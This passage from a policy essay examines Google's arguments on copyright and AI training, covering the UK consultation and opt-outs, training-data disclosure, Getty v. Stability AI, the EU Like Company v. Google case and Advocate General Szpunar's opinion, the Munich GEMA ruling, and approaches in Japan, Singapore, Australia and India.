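Many creators expected opting out to be so difficult that option 3 would amount to option 2, with nearly everything available for training, while several AI developers expected it to be so easy that owners would withdraw the most useful works and leave the exception with little effect. The UK Government concluded that it could not tell which would happen. Google's position is awkward because the more successful its opt-out is, the less training the exception would allow. This may be why it also wanted a separate exception for commercial research.

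Google-Extended does not cover AI answers in Google Search. In its letter, Google said the control governs only Gemini and Vertex AI, its service for businesses that build on Google's models. Google uses the same crawler for search results and AI answers, so a newspaper that blocks it to stay out of the answers also drops out of the results. The UK Government noted more generally that a business may lose sales if it blocks a crawler it needs for search.

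The proposed exception would have covered grounding as well as training, so Google could have used any page for AI answers unless the publisher had opted out, which publishers had no practical way to do. In June 2026, the competition authority partly addressed this by requiring Google to offer publishers a way to opt out. But the authority acted to protect publishers in their dealings with a dominant search engine, and its requirement does not decide whether copyright law allows the copying.

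### Disclosure of training data

An opt-out is of limited use to copyright owners who cannot find out whether developers respect it. In a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% of respondents said they had found that their work had been used to train AI, and 63% were unsure. Creative organisations therefore asked for a law requiring developers to disclose their training data.

Google argued that detailed disclosure was impossible because copyright needs no registration, so a developer cannot look up each work's status. It added that disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help attackers, and that the web changes too quickly for anyone to keep a summary current. Rights holders who sue can already obtain the relevant information through the courts. Google suggested that publishing information about web crawlers might show that a developer respects opt-outs, but warned that even this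 could expose commercial secrets.

The objection about registration is sound if developers must list every copyrighted work and its owner. It doesn't apply if they must list the websites their crawlers visited, because a developer can record a page's address without knowing who owns it. The list would remain an accurate record of what the developer copied even after the web changed. The UK Government took a similar view of what was practical, saying that developers could probably publish general summaries but might be unable to list every work.

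Disclosure through the courts is a poor substitute. A copyright owner must first sue, often without knowing whether the developer used the work. The government heard that parties were spending "huge and prohibitive sums" on exchanging evidence. A large picture agency can afford this much more easily than a photographer can.

By April 2025 Google had softened its tone, though its list of objections stayed almost the same. It had warned of "excessive transparency requirements" in its consultation response, but told the committee in its letter that "getting the detail right will be critical".

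### The creative industries' campaign

British newspapers printed the slogan "Make It Fair" across their front pages on the last day of the consultation. The same day, more than a thousand musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against option 3. Paul McCartney and Elton John also spoke out against it. Members of the House of Lords tried to add a disclosure duty to a bill on the use of data. The government resisted, but the final act required it to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

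The consultation drew 11,520 responses, about 10,100 through an online form and the rest by email. In an earlier official count, 88% of online respondents supported Option 1. That share fell to 81% once officials included the emails, and Option 3 received 3%. Many respondents copied or adapted campaigners' template answers, and officials counted each one separately. The percentages therefore reflect how well the creative industries organised and are a poor measure of public opinion.

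Industry groups also wrote their own objections, rather than copying templates. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that an opt-out reverses the basic rule of copyright, that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Film studios complained that they would bear the cost of protecting rights they already had. Support was lukewarm even among technology companies. The trade body techUK reported that some of its members regarded option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary".

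Many supporters of option 1 did not want new copyright rules because they thought existing law already required licences. They wanted disclosure so that they could enforce that law. They also had evidence that licensing was possible. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. But independent record labels said that only a few small developers had approached them, and a group representing individual creators said that few deals benefited its members.

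### Whether the law drives investment away

Google told the government that AI had become established in countries with fair use or broad mining exceptions, and that Britain needed similar rules to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It said AI could benefit Britain by up to £400 billion by 2030, but that figure comes from Google's own economic report and covers AI as a whole, not the effect of changing copyright law. The government expects most of the gains to come from businesses using AI, and British businesses can use models trained in America.

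The UK Government tested the investment argument in its impact assessment, and some of its findings support Google. Officials knew of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre, and concluded that copyright law effectively prevents such training. British companies produced about 11% of the world's notable models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

It is much harder to show that copyright caused the decline. The only change to the mining rules in that period, section 29A, loosened them, although the old restrictions may have mattered more once developers needed billions of documents. Training also requires cheap electricity and huge numbers of chips, and Britain has trouble supplying both. The output of the British AI sector more than doubled in 2024, to £12 billion, while the law stayed the same.

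Surveys of companies support the same conclusion. About one in three British AI start-ups said they were considering moving abroad. More than 25% of these cited funding and access to a larger market, while a little over 10% mentioned regulation, which includes far more than copyright. Only about 1% of British businesses said that legal risks from copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

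International comparisons are more favourable to Google. American academics found that technology and hardware companies in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development than those in countries with stricter rules. A technology trade association found that AI investment was also higher under flexible copyright laws. But the countries with fair use include the United States, South Korea and Israel, which have strong technology industries for many other reasons. The government also cautioned that the trade association's comparison did not show cause and effect.

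The better case for reform concerns small British companies that adapt existing models with specialised data. They may be unable to afford to move this work overseas, so British copyright law restricts them more than it does Google. Large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. An exception would let them train in Britain, but they would still need a reason to move. Google has shown that British law hinders AI training there, but it has not shown that an exception would bring much training to the country.

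### The government's retreat

On 18 March 2026 the UK Government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward" and declined to pursue option 2 for the time being. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) connected the decision with McCartney and John's opposition. The government gave broader reasons, including weak evidence and unsettled law abroad, and has not ruled out some form of new exception.

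The most popular alternative in the consultation was a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research or for public purposes such as detecting harmful material online. This resembles the commercial research exception Google requested. However, the version the government described would let a company adapt a model to search for new medicines but not train a general-purpose model such as Gemini.

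The creative industries did not get everything they wanted either. The government proposed to develop voluntary good practice on disclosure, to stay out of the licensing market and to make no new copyright rules for models trained abroad. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, had more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it was reviewing how creators control their work online and had not decided whether to impose such a duty. It said it would change copyright law only if confident that the changes were workable and would support both industries and the wider economy.

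For now, Britain still has option 0, which Google had called too unclear. Copyright owners keep their rights over training done in Britain, but the largest models are trained elsewhere.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images tested how British law applies to a model trained abroad when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It continued to claim that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain.

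British law forbids anyone to import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The High Court held in November 2025 that a model can be such an article, even though it is software and was trained abroad, but only if it contains or reproduces a copy of a protected work. The court found no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained Getty's pictures, so Getty lost on this point.

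The decision helps Google because it means that training a model on a work does not by itself make the model an infringing copy. However, the UK Government noted that another case could end differently if the evidence showed that a model contained copies, as it might for a heavily memorised book. American fair use would not necessarily protect Google then, because the British test is whether making the copy in Britain would have infringed copyright. Google might reply that it imports nothing when it runs Gemini on servers abroad and sends only answers to British users.

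Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The appeal may change the rules for importing models, but it can't settle whether a developer may train one in Britain without permission, because Getty abandoned that claim at trial.

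## The European Union and other countries

The European Union has the kind of exception that Britain considered and dropped. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out. Article 3 gives universities and similar bodies a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders cannot opt out of.

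Article 4 applies only to works the miner can lawfully access, such as an open web page or a journal the miner subscribes to. It does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine, and for online material the reservation should be machine-readable. A newspaper that does not reserve this right therefore allows mining, and the directive does not entitle it to payment.

The EU adopted these rules more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and rights holders argue that legislators did not have generative models in mind. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can now address that argument in its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*.

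### A singer, a lake and some dolphins

Like Company runs advertising-funded websites in Hungary. In July 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

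The company sued Google in Budapest over conduct from June 2023 to May 2024. It based its claim on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in its articles. Article 15 of the directive created this right to protect a publisher's investment in its publications. The right requires internet services to get permission before copying press articles online or making them available to the public, except for very short extracts.

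Like Company argued that Gemini's answers went beyond such extracts and replaced visits to its site, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. The company also argued that the mining exception did not cover Gemini's training, because the training caused economic harm and was not scientific research. The research argument is weak because Article 4 is not limited to scientific research.

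According to the law firm William Fry, Google replied that Gemini does not store articles and that any resemblance was incidental or a hallucination (text the model had made up). It added that Gemini's answers reached no "new public", because users could have read the original articles online, and that the text-and-data-mining exception applied in any case.

In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two concerned whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The other two concerned whether a chatbot that displays part of an article makes it available to the public, and whether the provider is responsible for the copying when a user's prompt refers to the article.

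### Szpunar's view of training

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges had begun deliberating but had not ruled by late November, and the law firm Hannes Snellman expects a judgment in 2027.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that Article 15 covers. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had already called the link between training and the facts of the case "spurious at best". Szpunar still discussed training to help the Court, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional.

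He concluded that using protected works to train a language model involves reproducing them. EU law gives owners control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" reproduction "by any means and in any form". That wording leaves little room for the argument Google made in Britain that training copies exist only in a technical sense, so Google needs the exception in Europe.

Szpunar thought it would generally have it. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". This is close to Google's description of training. The definition covers "any" such technique and does not obviously exclude one because of how a company later uses the results, although rights holders can object that a chatbot's purpose is to write new text, not to report correlations.

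Szpunar then applied the three-step test from international copyright treaties. An exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder. He found that allowing training under Article 4 met all three requirements. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he wrote that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such.

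Szpunar counted the loss of training fees and still favoured the exception, which is Google's preferred result. His reasoning is more candid than that of the two California judges who reached that result in 2025 by refusing to count lost fees at all. But his reasoning depends on owners being able to refuse, so the quality of the opt-out matters more in Europe than under American fair use.

Szpunar was fairly generous to copyright owners on how they can opt out. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that he accepted both robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid methods. He thought that even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Companies that sell language models may find it hard to argue that their crawlers cannot do so. Developers must also avoid obvious pirate sites and not circumvent technical protection.

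None of this helps an illustrator whose work appears on someone else's site, the problem that troubled the British government. Szpunar pointed to the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of large models as a way for owners to check whether developers respected their refusal. But a summary may show that a developer crawled a website without showing whether the developer used a particular picture.

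### Training outside the EU

Which country's copyright law applies normally depends on where the copying happens, so a developer that trains a model in Oregon and offers it in Lisbon may not need an EU exception. The AI Act, however, applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU and requires their providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.

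*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes this as an attempt to extend the Act to training outside the Union, and warns that the mismatch creates legal uncertainty. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* rejects the idea that the duty is extraterritorial. On that reading, the EU is setting a condition for selling a model in Europe, wherever it was trained, much as it does for cars built elsewhere.

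The second reading makes better sense of the Act, but it gives copyright owners less than it might seem. A regulator can penalise a provider for lacking a proper copyright policy, but an author who wants damages for copying in Oregon still has to show that some copyright law forbade it. That would most likely be American law, which allows a fair use defence. Even so, the EU has gone further than Britain, which decided against new copyright rules for models trained abroad.

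In 2025, Google reluctantly signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which includes commitments on copyright. As it did so, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned against rules that depart from existing EU copyright law.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has ruled on whether a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it, an issue that could not arise from the dolphin article. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, that this was reproduction and that the mining exception did not cover it. It also held OpenAI responsible for answers that repeated the lyrics, even though users had written the prompts.

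A week earlier, the High Court in London had found no copies in Stable Diffusion. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that simple prompts produced the lyrics, while Getty had no comparable evidence.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticised the German decision for treating incidental memorisation as infringement, which he thought stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the purpose of the mining exception. He has a point in practice, because a developer can't know in advance exactly which texts a model will memorise, and an exception that stops applying when the model memorises one offers little certainty. But the exception allows copying for analysis, and a model that can reproduce a whole lyric has kept more than the results of an analysis. The Munich court's approach also gives developers a reason to reduce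 memorisation, which Google calls a bug.

The ruling is a first-instance decision about another company's models, and it is compatible with Szpunar's view that training is generally allowed. Together, they suggest a workable rule for Europe, under which a developer may copy a song to train a model but needs permission if the model retains the lyrics. Google would have trouble complying with that rule, given how much of *Harry Potter* researchers extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

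### When an answer infringes

Szpunar wanted the Court to focus on how Gemini uses an article it fetches to answer a question, a process called grounding. He considered grounding an online use of a press publication and therefore covered by the publishers' right, and he saw no conflict with the principle that such rights are territorial.

The right protects how an article is written, not the news it reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Szpunar therefore proposed that a chatbot provider may infringe the reproduction right in two situations. In one, the chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or an effective technical block on scraping. In the other, the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If this happens systematically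 when users ask about the article, the provider generally also infringes the right to make it available to the public.

Suppose a newspaper reports on an open page that a minister hid a payment. Gemini may give the minister's name, the amount and the date in its own words, even if nobody then visits the newspaper, but it may not retell the story so closely that the reader gets the journalist's own account. Changing some of the words might not be enough, because Szpunar said a paraphrase can also infringe.

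Szpunar's test gives publishers less than they want. Their main complaint is lost readers, and a bare summary of the facts can draw away as many readers as a close retelling. Traffic to news sites has fallen as AI summaries replace lists of links, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). It is fair to call this a setback for Google, but the test would leave much of the lost traffic without a remedy. Szpunar did not want the right to give publishers a monopoly on the news itself.

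Like Company itself would probably lose. Szpunar thought its only example did not appear to meet his test. Much of Gemini's dolphin story was invented, which may mislead readers and embarrass the publisher but does not copy the publisher's expression.

Szpunar was less favourable to Google on liability and consent. In his view, a chatbot provider is liable if infringing use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent such use. Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures, he found. Google usually wants liability to fall on the user who misuses the tool. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers.

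The academic response has been mixed. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by an independent group of scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals without solving the problems of consent or the fair division of revenue. Another study of the case, Bonadio and Guadamuz's *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), discloses that Google funded it.

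### Whether publishers can bargain

Szpunar believed that his test would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, a competition scholar, disputed this by citing Szpunar's own acknowledgment that blocking Google's bots may also affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel pointed out that a publisher that blocks the bots risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. He also found that the opinion gave no source for 18 of its 34 premises about the market and cited none of the five competition authorities that had examined dealings between publishers and Google.

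His criticism is persuasive about Google, but it applies less to a chatbot company without a search engine, since a publisher can block that company's bots and lose little. It also supports competition law as much as broader copyright, because a publisher with a full right to refuse is still in a weak position if it loses readers by refusing. In August 2026, before Szpunar gave his opinion, Walker said that website owners could manage how their content appears in Google's AI search features. If publishers can do so without losing their place in the ordinary results, they are in a better position than Schrepel described.

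Member states may also be able to help publishers negotiate. Belgium passed a law in 2022 that sets up supervised negotiations over payment for the online use of press articles, and subsidiaries of Google and other companies have challenged it. On 19 November 2026 Szpunar advised that EU law does not, in principle, forbid such a system, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026). A state may require internet services to give publishers the information they need to work out a price, provided the publishers keep it confidential. But publishers must remain free to refuse the use or allow it without charge, and the state cannot force either side into a contract.

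This opinion is also only advisory. If the judges follow it, Belgium could require Google to negotiate and disclose figures, but not to buy a licence. Google could still choose not to use an article, or to use only its facts.

### Japan and Singapore as models

In August 2026 Walker asked for "a broad right to train and ground" with a machine-readable opt-out, in a speech in Singapore that Google published as *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property* (Walker, 2026). He praised Singapore, Japan and the EU for pioneering similar approaches. Their laws differ considerably:

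| | EU, Article 4 | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore, section 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Owner's opt-out | Yes | None in the statute | None, and contracts cannot override the exception |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | No express condition | Must be lawful |
| Main limit | Stops at a valid opt-out | No use for enjoying the work's expression, and no unreasonable harm to the owner | Copies may be used only for computational analysis |

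Japan's law is the closest to Google's theory of non-expressive use. Since 2019 it has allowed people to use a work if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. A company can copy novels to find patterns in sentences, but the exception does not cover copying them to deliberately train a model to reproduce them. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 that copying a database sold for data analysis could unreasonably harm its owner. It also said grounding may fall outside the exception if the system is meant to output the creative expression in the pages it fetches. Japan's law therefore fits Google's position on training better than it fits a right to ground.

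The mining exception in Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act expressly covers using a work as an example to improve a computer program, which describes AI training well. Developers cannot rely on the exception if they circumvent a paywall, and they can share their copies only for limited purposes, such as checking results. Copyright owners can keep their work behind a paywall, but they can't forbid mining of an open page through its terms of use.

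Japan and Singapore resemble the UK's option 2, which had no opt-out, and only the EU resembles option 3. Walker described "balanced regimes" as ones that let creators opt out, and used that feature to present Google's request as a reasonable middle way, but two of his three models lack it.

Walker also told his audience that copyright "has always focused on outputs, not inputs". But the EU's reproduction right applies to copies whether or not anyone sees an output, and Singapore would have had little reason to create an exception for inputs if copyright ignored them. Walker was more persuasive when he warned against requiring a separate commercial licence for every piece of public training data, though there are other ways to pay for the data.

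### Australia and India

Australia has no general fair use defence, only narrower exceptions for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. In a 2023 submission to a government review of AI regulation, Google asked for copyright rules that would allow fair use of protected material for AI training in Australia, with workable opt-outs. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of a text-and-data-mining exception in August 2025. Authors, musicians and news publishers objected strongly.

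In October 2025 Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. She asked an expert group to consider whether the country should introduce a paid collective licensing system or leave licensing voluntary. This was a clear defeat for Google, but it may not be permanent. IBTimes UK reported in 2026 that Australia was weighing the kind of exemption that Britain had abandoned.

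In December 2025 an Indian government committee published a working paper recommending a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue from commercial AI systems to a central body, which would distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for a text-and-data-mining exception with an opt-out, which Google also wants.

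The Indian plan would remove Google's most practical objection to payment. Developers would not have to find the owner of each web page or negotiate a price, and start-ups would owe nothing until they earned revenue. The central body would still have to decide how to divide the money, and little-known bloggers might never receive any. But developers would not be responsible for dividing it, so Google would have to rely on its argument that training should be free in principle.

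Creators, too, have reason to dislike the Indian proposal, which would pay them when their work is used for training but would not let them refuse. Article 4 gives European creators the right to refuse, though it doesn't entitle them to payment if they allow training.

Walker told his Singapore audience that Indian courts had "just followed this approach as well", meaning clear exceptions for training on publicly accessible content. He did not name a case. Even if a court ruled for developers under existing law, India's parliament could still adopt a compulsory licence.
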